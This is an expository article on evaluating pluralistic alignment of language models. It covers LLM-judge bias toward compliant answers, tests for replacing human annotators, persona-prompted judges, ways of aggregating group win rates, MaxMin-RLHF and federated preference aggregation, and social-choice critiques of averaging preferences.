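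When people disagree about which of two answers is better, a majority often still prefers one, and a judge that picks it is correct if the claim is about the majority. Wrong picks would do little harm to a win rate if they fell equally on both sides, but this judge's wrong picks favored compliance. When one answer complied with a sensitive request, the other refused, and people disagreed about which was better, the judge chose the compliant answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time.

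Suppose two models are compared on 100 prompts. People agree on which response is better for 60 of them, and each model wins 30. On the other 40, the first model answers directly, the second asks what the user meant, and people are evenly split over which is better. Each model has a human win rate of 50%. A language model judge that agrees with people on the 60 prompts but always prefers the direct answer on the other 40 gives the first model a win rate of 70%.

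Language-model judges can penalize models built with disagreement in mind. A developer might decide that its model should refuse whenever a substantial group thinks that complying is unsafe. Zhang, Wang and colleagues looked for such cases in WildBench, a benchmark with an automated judge, by examining the 50 prompts that their own software rated most divisive. In all 21 cases where one model complied and another refused, the judge preferred the one that complied. Models that asked for clarification lost in five of six cases. These are small numbers from a deliberately extreme sample, and not every pluralistic approach scored poorly. On ambiguous prompts, replies that covered several interpretations averaged 8.48 out of 10, while requests for clarification averaged 6.94.

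These results first appeared in 2024, and judges have improved since then. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) measures how agreement within a panel of three people changes when a model replaces one of them. On its scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. On MultiPref, three people scored 0.28. Replacing one person with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised this to 0.33, while GPT-5.6 Terra lowered it to 0.24. On DICES-350, a set of safety ratings on which people score only 0.20, all five Gemini and GPT judges lowered agreement to between 0.06 and 0.16.

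The better language-model judges now match or exceed another person at identifying what people have in common, at least on some tasks. Recognizing that people are divided is a different skill. A judge that makes a divided panel more unanimous may be hiding a real disagreement. Omar and colleagues consider raising agreement in this way as undesirable as lowering it if the goal is to represent different perspectives.

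### How selection removes the minority reading

Evaluators usually choose a judge by comparing several models' verdicts with human ones and keeping the model that agrees best. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) showed how this can affect a minority view. Three examiners trained by the Thai Bar Council and 26 language models graded the same 15 essay answers. Every grader had the question, the official grading rules, the model answer and the candidate's essay.

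On ten of the answers, people and models gave similar scores. The other five were responses to a question whose grading rules didn't cover candidates who reach the right conclusion but leave out the decisive section of the law. Two examiners treated this as good work and gave 6 to 8 out of 10, while the third gave 1 or 2. Agreement among the examiners on these five answers was −0.34, worse than chance.

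The researchers classified each model by its average score on the three answers that showed the omission most clearly. Of the 26 models, 22 scored in or near the majority's range and three fell in between. GPT-5.4 Nano averaged 2.33, close to the dissenter, but did not stay in the dissenter's range. No model reproduced the minority reading, and the majority cluster included models of every size, price and vendor tested. Across all 15 answers, agreement was 0.77 among three leading models and 0.36 among the examiners. The models agreed mostly because they had filled the gap in the rules the same way, so their higher agreement does not show that they were more reliable graders.

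Suppose the examiners give an answer 7, 7 and 1.5, for an average of about 5.2. A judge that agrees with the majority and gives 7 is 1.8 points from the average, while one that agrees with the dissenter and gives 1.5 is 3.7 points away, so the evaluator discards the second judge. A judge that gives 5.2 would win, although none of the examiners thinks that score is right. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found a related problem in software tasks. When human raters disagreed, comparing judges with a pooled human label often made the judges appear to match or surpass people.

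The Thai study is small. The "minority" is one examiner, and the split comes from a few answers to a single question. Another panel of three might have agreed or included two strict examiners. The 22 models may also have learned from similar text, so their judgments may not be independent. We can't infer from the study how often models miss minority views. But whatever the size of the panel, a judge that consistently shares a minority's reading will look inaccurate when the evaluator selects judges by comparing them with the average.

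Evaluators do select judges this way. *Silent Arbitration* (2026), a study of conflicting instructions, compared five judges and chose DeepSeek-v3.2 because it was close to the center of the panel, agreeing with the majority of the others 84% of the time. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) applied the same filter to people, leaving out one of six human annotators because that annotator's agreement with the rest was 0.49, against 0.56 among the other five. Neither study was testing a claim of pluralism. An evaluator who is testing one should first find out whether an outlier is careless or just different, for instance by repeating some items and asking for reasons. A careless judge will contradict itself, while one that is just different may have a coherent reading of the rules, as the strict Thai examiner did.

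### Judges that answer for a group

Persona prompting seems to avoid this problem by giving each group its own judge. Occhipinti and colleagues tested it on 23 open-weight models, using 43,402 ratings in which 971 people judged how offensive, polite or intimate texts were.

Without a persona, all the judges were closest to college-educated annotators, and most matched White annotators better than Black or Asian ones. Adding a persona made little difference on average to instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, because gains for White annotators and men offset losses for Asian annotators, women and especially Black annotators. In offensiveness ratings, telling a judge to answer as a Black person reduced its similarity to real Black annotators by 0.074. The loss for Black women was 0.087.

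The researchers also compared how far each group's average rating of offensiveness differed from everyone's with how far the persona moved the judge. Ratings here run from 0 to 1, and in a faithful simulation the two columns would match:

| Group | Real difference from everyone | Shift caused by the persona |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
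| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |

Women rated the comments almost exactly as everyone did, but the judges predicted that they would take more offense. For Black annotators, the judges predicted the direction of the difference correctly but overstated its size by about half. Larger models matched people better overall but gained no more from a persona. Models without instruction tuning improved for every group with a persona, so the tuning may be why the others didn't. Each text had only about six ratings, so the spread for any one group often rests on very few people. The researchers did check that uneven numbers of annotators didn't explain the main pattern.

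The largest recent test, *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026), prompted three leading models to answer opinion survey questions as members of groups defined by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment. It compared their answers with responses to ten high-quality surveys in the United States and Canada. The models' answers for specific groups were less accurate than giving every group the survey's overall average. They were least accurate for racial and ethnic minorities and for people with less education, lower incomes or no work. Depending on the topic, the models made groups look too similar or too different, and they rarely identified which groups differed most.

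A stereotype of a group can easily be less accurate than a population average that uses no information about the group. In the car-free streets example, the city's overall split was closer to the views of residents with limited mobility than a caricature that gave them all the group's majority view.

The newest models do somewhat better. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) expresses accuracy as the number of real group members an evaluator would have to survey to do equally well. Across twenty groups, using the overall result as the estimate for every group was worth 15 people. Eleven GPT and Claude models ranged from 6 people for GPT-6-luna to 27 for Claude Fable 5.2, so the best models now beat that baseline, but not by much. When the prompt included the real overall result and asked only for the breakdown by group, Claude Fable 5.2 rose to 163 and all eleven models beat the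 baseline. The models seem to predict differences between groups better than they predict overall opinion.

This is a promising way to use language models, but a human survey must supply the overall result. The method also concerns survey questions, and a new pair of chatbot answers has no overall result until people compare them.

The remaining errors have no simple correction, because studies disagree about their direction. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reported for the Pew Research Center that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate differences between groups. *Necessary for What?* (2026) found that models flatten or even reverse differences in attitudes between groups, most sharply for religious and ethnic groups. An evaluator who shrank every predicted difference because of the Pew result would make the flattening worse.

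Language models predict a person's survey answers more accurately when they have more information about that person. The review *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,052 US adults in which accuracy rose from 60.4% with demographics alone to 72.8% with interviews and other survey answers. People who were asked the same questions twice gave the same answer 79.5% of the time. But an evaluator who has already interviewed 1,052 people could also ask them to judge some answers.

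### A test for replacing people

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a way to decide whether a model may replace human annotators. It asks whether the model represents the panel as well as one of the panel's own members does:

1. At least three people and the model label the same items, usually 50 to 100 of them.
2. The evaluator sets one person aside. For each item, the evaluator measures how well the model's label matches those of the remaining people, and how well the absent person's label matches them.
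3. The evaluator computes $\rho^f$, the share of items on which the model matches at least as well as the absent person, and $\rho^h$, the share on which the person matches at least as well as the model. Equal matches count toward both.
4. A statistical test checks whether $\rho^f > \rho^h - \varepsilon$. The allowance $\varepsilon$ favors the model because people cost more. Calderon and colleagues use 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.
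5. The evaluator repeats this for every person and corrects for having run several tests.
6. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

Suppose the model matches the others better than the absent person does on 18 of 100 items, worse on 22 and equally well on 60. Then $\rho^f$ is 0.78 and $\rho^h$ is 0.82. Before the correction, the model wins this comparison with an allowance of 0.2 ($p$ is about 0.007) but not with an allowance of 0.1 ($p$ is about 0.17). The evaluator should therefore fix the allowance before seeing the results.

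The test improved on reporting a correlation and describing it as high. In the original experiments, at least one of six models passed on each of nine datasets. None passed on the tenth, MT-Bench, where experts compared two chatbot conversations. That task is the most similar to the evaluations discussed here.

### What a pass means for each group

Passing overall is very little evidence that a model agrees with any one group. Suppose three younger panelists always choose answer A, two older panelists always choose B, and the model always chooses A. When the evaluator sets aside a younger panelist, the model and that panelist each match two of the remaining four. When the evaluator sets aside an older panelist, the model matches three of the remaining four and that panelist matches only one. The model does at least as well as every panelist on every item, even though it always disagrees with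 both older panelists.

Calderon and colleagues proved that the best possible judge under their test predicts the majority vote or, for numerical ratings, the mean. They suggest a modification for subjective tasks where minority opinions matter, but the standard version does not protect those opinions.

Omar and colleagues, who include Calderon, Reichart and Dror, offer a version that is easier to run by group. The original needs the same people to label every item, but large collections of preferences rarely work that way. The new test repeatedly draws a random sample of items, takes three human verdicts on each, and replaces one of them with the model's. It then compares agreement in the all-human panels, $R_h$, with agreement in the mixed panels, $R_m$. With the default settings, the model passes if

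$$R_m - R_h + 0.1\,(1 - R_h) > 0$$

in at least 95% of the draws. If people agree at 0.40, for example, the mixed panels may fall to about 0.34 before the model fails.

The evaluator tests a judge separately for each group, such as older residents, using only human verdicts from that group. The simulations by Omar and colleagues show why separate tests are necessary. When a large group and a small group disagreed, a model that followed the large group usually passed the overall test, while one that followed the small group rarely did.

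No single verdict can satisfy two groups that want opposite things, so a general judge can pass in every group only if the groups largely agree on the items tested. Where they disagree, each group needs its own judge. The evaluator should compare a persona-prompted judge with the same model without a persona and with the overall human verdict. If the persona-prompted judge doesn't beat both, the persona adds nothing. The evaluator should also check performance separately on items that divide the groups, since a judge can pass by doing well on the easy ones.

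Group tests require many human verdicts. If each of five groups gives three verdicts on each of 100 items, the total is 1,500, assuming no verdict counts for two groups. Even then, a good judge may fail by chance. In the simulations, judges that were better than people passed 88% of the time with 100 items and 98% with 200. If the results for the five groups are independent, a judge that good would pass in all five only 53% of the time with 100 items, but 90% with 200. A failure with few items may just mean that the evaluator needs more data.

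A pass can also mislead, because the permitted loss grows as people agree less. A judge that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where agreement is at least 0.2. A group divided 40 to 35 may not reach that level, and if it does, the test still favors the judge that follows the larger side.

### When an automated verdict is usable

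Despite these problems, automated judges are useful because they are cheap and fast, don't get tired, and can score far more text than a human panel. Occhipinti and colleagues scored about 268,000 combinations of text and group for each model. An evaluator can also rerun the same judge with the same instructions on next year's model, as long as the judge's developer keeps that version available. Human voters, by contrast, change over time, as Chen and colleagues found when Arena's visitors became harder to please.

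Human panels are also an imperfect standard. When Omar and colleagues used a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, the model judges passed the test in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset. In 49 of those 71, replacing a person with the model increased agreement. The test worked well on one set of images that also had independent correct labels. Eight of the nine judge setups that were at least as accurate as people passed, and all 36 that were less accurate failed.

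Automated judges are most reliable when the answer doesn't depend on who is asked. For example, a judge can check whether a reply about car-free streets mentions all three of the residents' positions, and people can verify a sample of its verdicts. Automated judges can also help identify which prompts need human judges. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained models to predict the spread of human ratings instead of a single score. Given a pair of responses that sharply divided raters and another pair, their best version would rank the divisive pair higher about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is too weak to replace a human panel, but it could help direct a limited budget toward the prompts that most need one.

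A language model's verdicts can support a claim about what a group prefers if three conditions are met. Members of the group have judged a sample of the same kind of prompts and answers, the model has passed a test against their verdicts on the items where people disagree, and it predicts their verdicts better than the overall human result does. Without any verdicts from the group, the evaluator has only a prediction and should label it as one.

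The evaluator must also repeat the check whenever the judge, its instructions or the subject changes. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) illustrates how much the choice of model can matter. When two models simulated survey answers on whether vaccines are safe, GPT-5.4-mini predicted that everyone would say they are, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted much more skepticism than people had expressed.

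## What averages and win rates hide

An evaluator with reliable verdicts from every group still has to combine them. Suppose 1,000 people each compare a new model with an old one, with no ties. Group A has 800 people, and 60% of them prefer the new model. Group B has the other 200, and 30% of them prefer it. The new model gets 480 votes from group A and 60 from group B.

If a new model wins 60% of 800 votes from one group and 30% of 200 votes from another, its pooled win rate is 54%, because every vote counts equally. Weighting the two groups equally gives 45%, and the worst-group result is 30%. The laboratory can correctly report that most votes favor its new model, and a critic can correctly reply that the old model wins when the groups are weighted equally.

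The headline also depends on who turned up. If group A supplies a share $a$ of the votes, the pooled win rate is

$$0.6a + 0.3(1-a) = 0.3 + 0.3a,$$

which is above 50% only if $a$ is more than two thirds. At 70% the new model wins with 51%, and at 60% it loses with 48%, although nobody in either group has changed their mind.

A reader who knows only the 54% headline and the 80/20 split can't work out how often group B chose the new model. Group B's win rate could be anywhere from 0%, if group A's was 67.5%, to 100%, if group A's was 42.5%. The headline can also rise while group B's win rate falls sharply. If the next release raises the win rate to 66% in group A and halves it to 15% in group B, the headline rises to 55.8%.

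### Choosing the weights

Weighting groups equally makes small groups visible, but the result then depends on how the evaluator defines the groups. Wu and Bodhwani point out that splitting one perspective in two can increase its influence without any change in opinion. If group A prefers the new model 60% of the time and group B prefers it 30% of the time, the equal-group average is 45%. Splitting A into two groups that both prefer the new model 60% of the time raises the average to 50%, and splitting B in the same way lowers it to 40%.

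The worst-group result doesn't change when an evaluator splits a group into identical halves. But it leaves out everyone outside the worst-off group, so a model that wins 30% of the time in each of two groups gets the same score as one that wins 60% of the time in one and 30% in the other. When there are many small groups, the lowest result may also be low just by chance.

*MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) shows that the choice of weights matters with real preference data. It trains a small Llama model by direct preference optimization and measures how much more probable the model makes the answers people preferred than the answers they rejected. When people are grouped by education, the groups with few members tend to fall below both the pooled and equal-group averages in PRISM and Community Alignment. The paper's own training method improves the equal-group average on PRISM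 but leaves the pooled average about the same, so an evaluator who looked only at the pooled average would miss most of the improvement.

### Errors that cancel

Giving groups equal weight doesn't stop errors in opposite directions from cancelling out. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical example with two groups of the same size and a question with two options. In the first group, 80% of people choose the first option, and in the second, 20% do. A model answering on behalf of each group chooses that option 20% of the time for the first group and 80% for the second, so the average across the groups is still 50%.

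Overall, half of the people choose the first option, and the model chooses it in half of its answers. The total variation distance between the two overall splits is therefore zero, but within each group it is 0.6. The errors cancel exactly because the groups have equal weights.

The result here depends on the order of the calculation. Averaging the answers and then measuring the distance gives 0, while measuring the distance within each group and then averaging gives 0.6. The same problem can arise when an evaluator averages different tests, as Zhao and colleagues found when increases and decreases in sycophancy largely offset one another.

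### Strength of preference

A win rate counts a mild preference and a strong objection as one vote each. In the 80/20 example, 540 people prefer the new model and 460 prefer the old one, including 140 members of group B. Suppose those 140 feel $k$ times as strongly as everyone else. Weighted by strength of feeling, the new model gets 540 and the old model gets $320 + 140k$, so a moderate difference in intensity, with $k$ above about 1.6, is enough to put the old model ahead.

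Training loses the same information. Imai and colleagues note that direct preference optimization normally treats all comparisons as equally strong, so common but weak preferences can outweigh rare but strong ones. Their method allows strength to vary and infers its distribution from people's choices. An evaluator could also ask judges how much better one answer is, but people use rating scales differently. There is also a dispute in the theory of mean utility over whether anyone should add up preference strengths across people.

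Forced choices can also produce a winner when a judge has hardly any preference. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two older OpenAI models that scored answers out of ten and picked winners. The mean gap between the paired answers was only 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini, and neither judge's scores differed significantly between the two sides. The judges still picked winners, and on many questions with almost no gap in the scores, their choice often changed across repeats of the same comparison.

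### Ties

How an evaluator handles ties can change a group's influence as well as its score. Suppose group A never ties. In group B, the new model wins 10% of comparisons, loses 50% and ties 40%. Counting a tie as half a win gives group B a win rate of 30%, as before, and the pooled figure is still 54%. If the evaluator discards ties, group B's win rate drops to 20 out of 120, or 17%, but the pooled figure rises slightly, to 54.3%, because group B now supplies only 13% of the remaining votes.

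A draw may not mean that two models are equally good. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied three sets of votes from Chatbot Arena and its offshoots for search and images, in which 30 to 40% of comparisons were draws. They went through the votes in order, using the ratings at each point to predict the next result. When they stopped letting draws move the models' ratings closer together, the predictions improved by 0.5 to 3% on average, depending on the rating system. Leaving out the same number of votes at random didn't help. Draws were over a third more likely on very easy prompts and on highly objective ones, but whether the models had similar ratings made little difference. A language model labeled the prompts for difficulty and objectivity, so this explanation for draws is less certain than the improvement in prediction.

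If ties depend mostly on the question, a group that asks easier questions will have more ties. Discarding them reduces the group's weight, and counting them as half wins pulls its win rate toward 50%, in both cases for reasons unrelated to the group's taste.

Some draws also mean that the voter disliked both answers. On the unchanged pairs that Chen and colleagues studied, "both are bad" accounted for about 17% of votes. If an evaluator counts such a vote as half a win, a group that rejects every answer from both models produces the same 50% win rate as a group that is delighted with both.

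### The choice of opponent

Group B's members may have given the new model a 30% win rate because they liked the old one unusually well, not because they dislike the new one. Against a third model, the new one might win 55% of the time in group A and 65% in group B. The pooled win rate would be 57%, and group A would be the worst-off group.

A model's win rate may also differ between groups because each group compared it with different opponents. Chatbot Arena changes how often it shows each model as it adds and retires models. Chen and colleagues estimate that an average model from Arena's comparisons in August 2024 would score about 78% against an average one from May 2023. If one group voted mostly in 2023 and another mostly in 2024, the same model would face much stronger competition in the second group, and an evaluator could mistake the resulting gap in win rates for a difference in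 taste. Comparing the groups on the same opponents, in the same proportions, avoids this mistake.

Comparing every model with the same opponent solves that problem, but the ranking of the other models can then depend on which opponent is chosen, because judges' preferences can be circular. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that language-model judges can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

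### Trade-offs and avoidable losses

The gap between groups A and B may reflect a real trade-off, where no available model serves group B better without serving group A worse. Or it may be an avoidable loss, where the laboratory passed over a model that would have served group B better and group A at least as well.

An evaluator can't tell which it is from one comparison, and has to test several models. Suppose two more candidates, Maple and Cedar, face the old model under the same conditions:

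| Model | Group A | Group B | Pooled (80/20) | Equal-group | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| New | 60% | 30% | 54% | 45% | 30% |
| Maple | 60% | 44% | 56.8% | 52% | 44% |
| Cedar | 52% | 56% | 52.8% | 54% | 52% |

The evaluator plots each model as a dot, with group A's result on the horizontal axis and group B's on the vertical axis. Choosing a model causes an avoidable loss if another dot lies directly above it, directly to its right, or both above and to the right. Maple is directly above the new model, so choosing the new model over Maple lowers group B's result by 14 points without improving group A's. Cedar is above and to the right of the old model, so keeping the old model is also a mistake.

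Maple scores eight points higher than Cedar with group A and twelve points lower with group B. Maple has the higher pooled average when group A has more than 60% of the weight, and Cedar does when group A has less. Cedar has the higher equal-group average and the better worst-group result.

An average can pass over an option that everyone could accept, even when the groups' preferences conflict. If the laboratory promises that neither group will prefer the old model to its replacement, choosing Maple would break that promise and choosing Cedar would not, yet Maple has the higher pooled average. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) proves a similar result about spending a limited budget for feedback. Maximizing the unweighted average can leave one subgroup far below its minimum requirement even when the budget could meet both groups' requirements, though suitable weights can fix this.

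Small gaps between dots on the plot may be noise, so a one-point difference isn't enough to call a loss avoidable. A trade-off among the tested models may also disappear when somebody trains a better model.

### An experiment that protected the minority

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, tried to train such a model. They first showed what happens when a developer trains a single reward model on the preferences of a majority and a minority. GPT-4 played the users in both groups, and the researchers varied the ratio between them. Accuracy here is how often the reward model agreed with a group's preferences on test data. Weighting the groups by their share of the training users gives the last column:

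| Majority to minority | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Equal-group average | Pooled average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 60.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 58.8% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 56.8% | 68.9% |

Between the first row and the last, the reward model's predictions of the minority's choices went from fairly accurate to worse than chance. The pooled average hardly changed, because the minority's share of it shrank as the model's accuracy on the minority's choices fell.

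The proposed remedy, MaxMin-RLHF, uses the egalitarian rule from social choice theory, which ranks arrangements by how well the worst-off person does. The method sorts users into clusters with similar preferences and trains a separate reward model for each cluster. It then repeatedly finds the cluster that the language model serves worst and adjusts the model to serve that cluster better. In the simulations, every user was in the right cluster after four rounds of sorting.

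In a small demonstration with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated users wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary training produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority, while MaxMin produced reviews that were both positive and short. The two preferences were compatible, so the minority's loss was avoidable.

The researchers also trained a larger model, Tulu2-7B, for three pairs of groups with differing preferences. GPT-4 compared the results with the original Tulu2-7B on 50 prompts. These are the win rates for one pair:

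| Training method | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMin | 57.5% | 60.0% |
| Single reward, 1:1 | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Single reward, 2:1 | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| Single reward, 6:1 | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 55.1% | 45.1% |

The MaxMin model did better than three of the four alternatives for both the majority and the minority. The fourth, the 2:1 model, did 0.3 points better than MaxMin for the majority but 16 points worse for the minority. In the other two pairs, MaxMin also gave the minority its best result, and no other method did more than about one point better for the majority.

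This is encouraging but not strong evidence. With 50 prompts, a win rate has a standard error of about seven points, so the consistency across the three pairs is more persuasive than any one gap. The MaxMin model appears to have learned from equal numbers of users in each group, which makes the 1:1 model its fairest comparison. It beat that model for both groups in all three pairs, usually by a few points. GPT-4 played the users and scored the results, so no real member of a minority judged anything, and a caricature of either group would have gone unnoticed.

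The evaluators would also have chosen MaxMin if they had pooled the win rates. In the pair shown, even a 10:1 weighting gives MaxMin 57.7%, against 54.2% for the model trained on the 10:1 mix. The problem was training on a single reward, and evaluators could have seen it in the pooled average as soon as somebody built the alternative.

### Comparing aggregation rules

MaxMin optimizes for one group at a time, which may waste what the others could contribute. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) compared a rule similar to MaxMin with three others. In federated training, each group keeps its data and returns only a score for each of the model's answers. The groups were countries in the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys, and a small program that predicted each country's opinions supplied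 the scores. A central server combined the scores and used the result to train Gemma, a Google model with about two billion parameters.

The server took the lowest country's score, the highest, the average, or an adaptive combination that gave more weight to countries the model had served badly so far. In one task, the model estimated how a country's answers would be distributed over the options. With the researchers' main distance measure, the rules were nearly indistinguishable. The average distance was 0.05 under three rules and 0.03 when the server used the highest score, while the distance for the worst-off country was 0.06 or 0.07 under all four. (Here the lowest distance is best.)

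The differences were larger when the model had to rank the options. The score runs from 0 to 1 and rewards putting options in the right places, especially near the top:

| Rule | Average country | Worst-off country |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Lowest score | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Highest score | 0.54 | 0.45 |

Training on the lowest score did worse than training on the average, both for the average country and for the worst-off one. A rule that targets the worst-off group during training may therefore not help that group on new questions. Of the adaptive rule and the plain average, one had the better average score and the other had the better minimum. The paper's discussion lists the adaptive rule's minimum as 0.61, but in the table 0.61 is its average and 0.45 is its minimum.

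In *APPA*, the same researchers (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) extended the work to three small models and added surveys of American demographic groups. They report that the adaptive rule improved the worst-off group's score by up to 28% over averaging. When models predicted the distribution of answers in different countries, the adaptive rule gave all three the highest average and the highest minimum score, so the losses under the other rules were avoidable. The results for American groups were mixed. With two of the models, plain averaging served some groups better than the adaptive rule did and others worse. With the smallest model, training on the lowest score produced a higher average than the adaptive rule did, 0.82 to 0.78.

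Both studies show that the evaluator has to measure each group's result after training and can't infer it from the fairness of the rule. They used multiple-choice questions and predicted opinions, so they don't show how people would rate the models' conversations.

### Whose feedback, and what happens to disagreement

For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. All groups rated answers drawn from a common set, written in response to prompts about gender, so differences in topic can't explain the differences in ratings, though they might in PRISM.

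Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Black participants rated them 44% higher than White participants did for emotional awareness, meaning how well an answer recognizes feelings. Participants disagreed in about 85% of cases.

Ali and colleagues trained seven models on the ratings of different groups. Models trained on women's ratings produced less toxic answers than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings showed more emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings showed more than those trained on Black participants'. The differences were three to five percentage points.

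The experiment can't show that some groups give better feedback, because GPT-4o-mini, rather than the groups themselves, scored the trained models. Black participants had rated the original answers as more emotionally aware than White participants had, so they may have judged emotional awareness differently from GPT-4o-mini. A model trained on their ratings could suit them well and still get a lower score from GPT-4o-mini. The researchers found that GPT-4o-mini agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but that doesn't show whether it agreed with each group of participants.

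The experiment on disagreement is more useful for choosing an averaging rule. The researchers trained models on the same toxicity ratings after handling disagreement in five ways, and measured how far toxicity fell compared with an untrained model:

| Treatment of disagreement | Fall in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings | 0.229 |
| Take the majority vote | 0.158 |
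| Keep one participant's rating | 0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous cases | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. Averaging did almost as well, even though it also reduces several ratings to one. An average moves toward a dissenting rating, which a majority vote discards. If two people rate an answer 1 for toxicity and a third rates it 5, the majority rating is 1 and the average is about 2.3, which rounds to 2. The result for unanimous cases may have been very weak simply because participants disagreed so often that few answers can have remained.

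Strength of opinion mattered too. Training on the full five-point scale reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.225 for a three-point scale and 0.198 for a simple agree or disagree. But toxicity as GPT-4o-mini measured it is only one outcome. Nobody asked the dissenters whether they were happier with the model, and lower toxicity isn't evidence that they were.

### When a pooled average is the right number

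Suppose a city must choose between two drafts of a leaflet about car-free streets. If 54% of residents prefer the new draft, a resident picked at random is more likely than not to prefer it. That is worth knowing when everyone will receive the same leaflet. The pooled average measures this share directly, provided its weights match the city's residents rather than the people who voted.

An equal-group average would give each member of group B four times the weight of a member of group A. The city may have good reasons for that, such as a long history of ignoring group B, but it would have to state them. Using the worst-group result would let group B alone determine the outcome whenever it was the less satisfied group, even if the new draft made a small difference to its members and a large one to everyone else.

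Another advantage of the pooled average is that, if every group has some weight, it always ranks a model higher than an alternative when the model is better for one group and no worse for the others. The worst-group result can leave such models tied, as it does for the two that both score 30% in group B but score 60% and 30% in group A.

Critics of pooling can fairly reply that a majority's preference is not pluralism. Wu and Bodhwani answer that no averaging rule is correct for every purpose, and that the choice of rule should depend on the claim being made. An evaluator estimating what a population prefers should weight each group by its share of that population, while one who wants to protect the worst-served group has a different aim and should say so. The 54% supports the claim that most of a stated population prefers the new model, if that population really is split 80/20. It doesn't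 support the claim that the model serves both groups.

The defense is also weaker when different people can receive different answers. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give an example with two groups of equal size and two possible answers. Each group gets a benefit of 1 from its favorite answer and 0 from the other. If everyone gets the same answer, or the same random mix of the two, the average benefit is 1/2. If the system knows which group each user belongs to, it can give each group its favorite, which removes the trade-off between the groups and raises the average to 1.

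They tested a method of this kind on people's ratings of four coffees. For the worst-served group, the best single choice would have given on average 28% more satisfaction than a standard method that ignored groups, and 8% more than the group-aware method. Coffee is a much easier case than politics, and the gain depends on group membership being related to taste. The researchers prove that when the two are unrelated, knowing the group can't improve on the best worst-case guarantee. But many chatbots already remember their users and accept personal instructions, so a developer who defends a pooled average by saying that one model must serve everyone should also explain why everyone must get the same answer.

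## Social choice arguments against the mean preference

A majority vote between two drafts of a city leaflet shows which draft more residents prefer, but not which does residents more good on average. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision, offers two objections to averaging. The first is that votes do not reveal mean utility, the average of how much people value an option, though better data can answer this objection. The second is that mean utility is the wrong goal even if an evaluator could measure it perfectly, so more data cannot settle it.

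### How a vote can miss the mean

Suppose three quarters of a model's users value answer x at 0.6 and answer y at 0.5, while the other quarter value x at 0 and y at 1. Mean utility is higher for y (0.625) than for x (0.45).

People don't always vote for the answer they value more, especially when the difference is small. Theorists often assume that each person follows a private Bradley–Terry model and chooses x with probability

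$$\sigma\big(\beta\,[u(x)-u(y)]\big), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Here $u(x)$ is that person's utility for x, and $\beta$ is choice sharpness, which measures how reliably people pick what they prefer. At $\beta = 10$, members of the larger group pick x 73% of the time and members of the smaller group almost never do, so x wins with about 55% of the votes. At $\beta = 5$, the larger group picks x only 62% of the time, and x loses with about 47%. With everyone's utilities held fixed, the winner changes at a $\beta$ of about 7.

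People who slightly prefer x often vote for y by mistake, while people who strongly prefer y rarely vote for x, so the mistakes give information about how strong people's preferences are. If everyone always voted for the option they preferred, that information would be lost and x would win 75% of the votes.

Collecting more votes doesn't help. If every user valued x 0.02 above y, x would again win about 55% of the votes at $\beta = 10$, but x would have the higher mean utility. An evaluator who sees only the 55% can't tell the two groups of users apart. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that the same thing can happen whenever the curve linking utility differences to votes is not a straight line.

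### Hidden context and the Borda score

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a person's choice but is missing from the data used to fit the scores, such as the voter's identity. They imagine a company that trains an assistant for American college applicants on its customers' votes. Most customers have high incomes and vote against answers about the Pell Grant, an aid program for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. Most users gain a little convenience, but poorer students may never learn how they could afford college.

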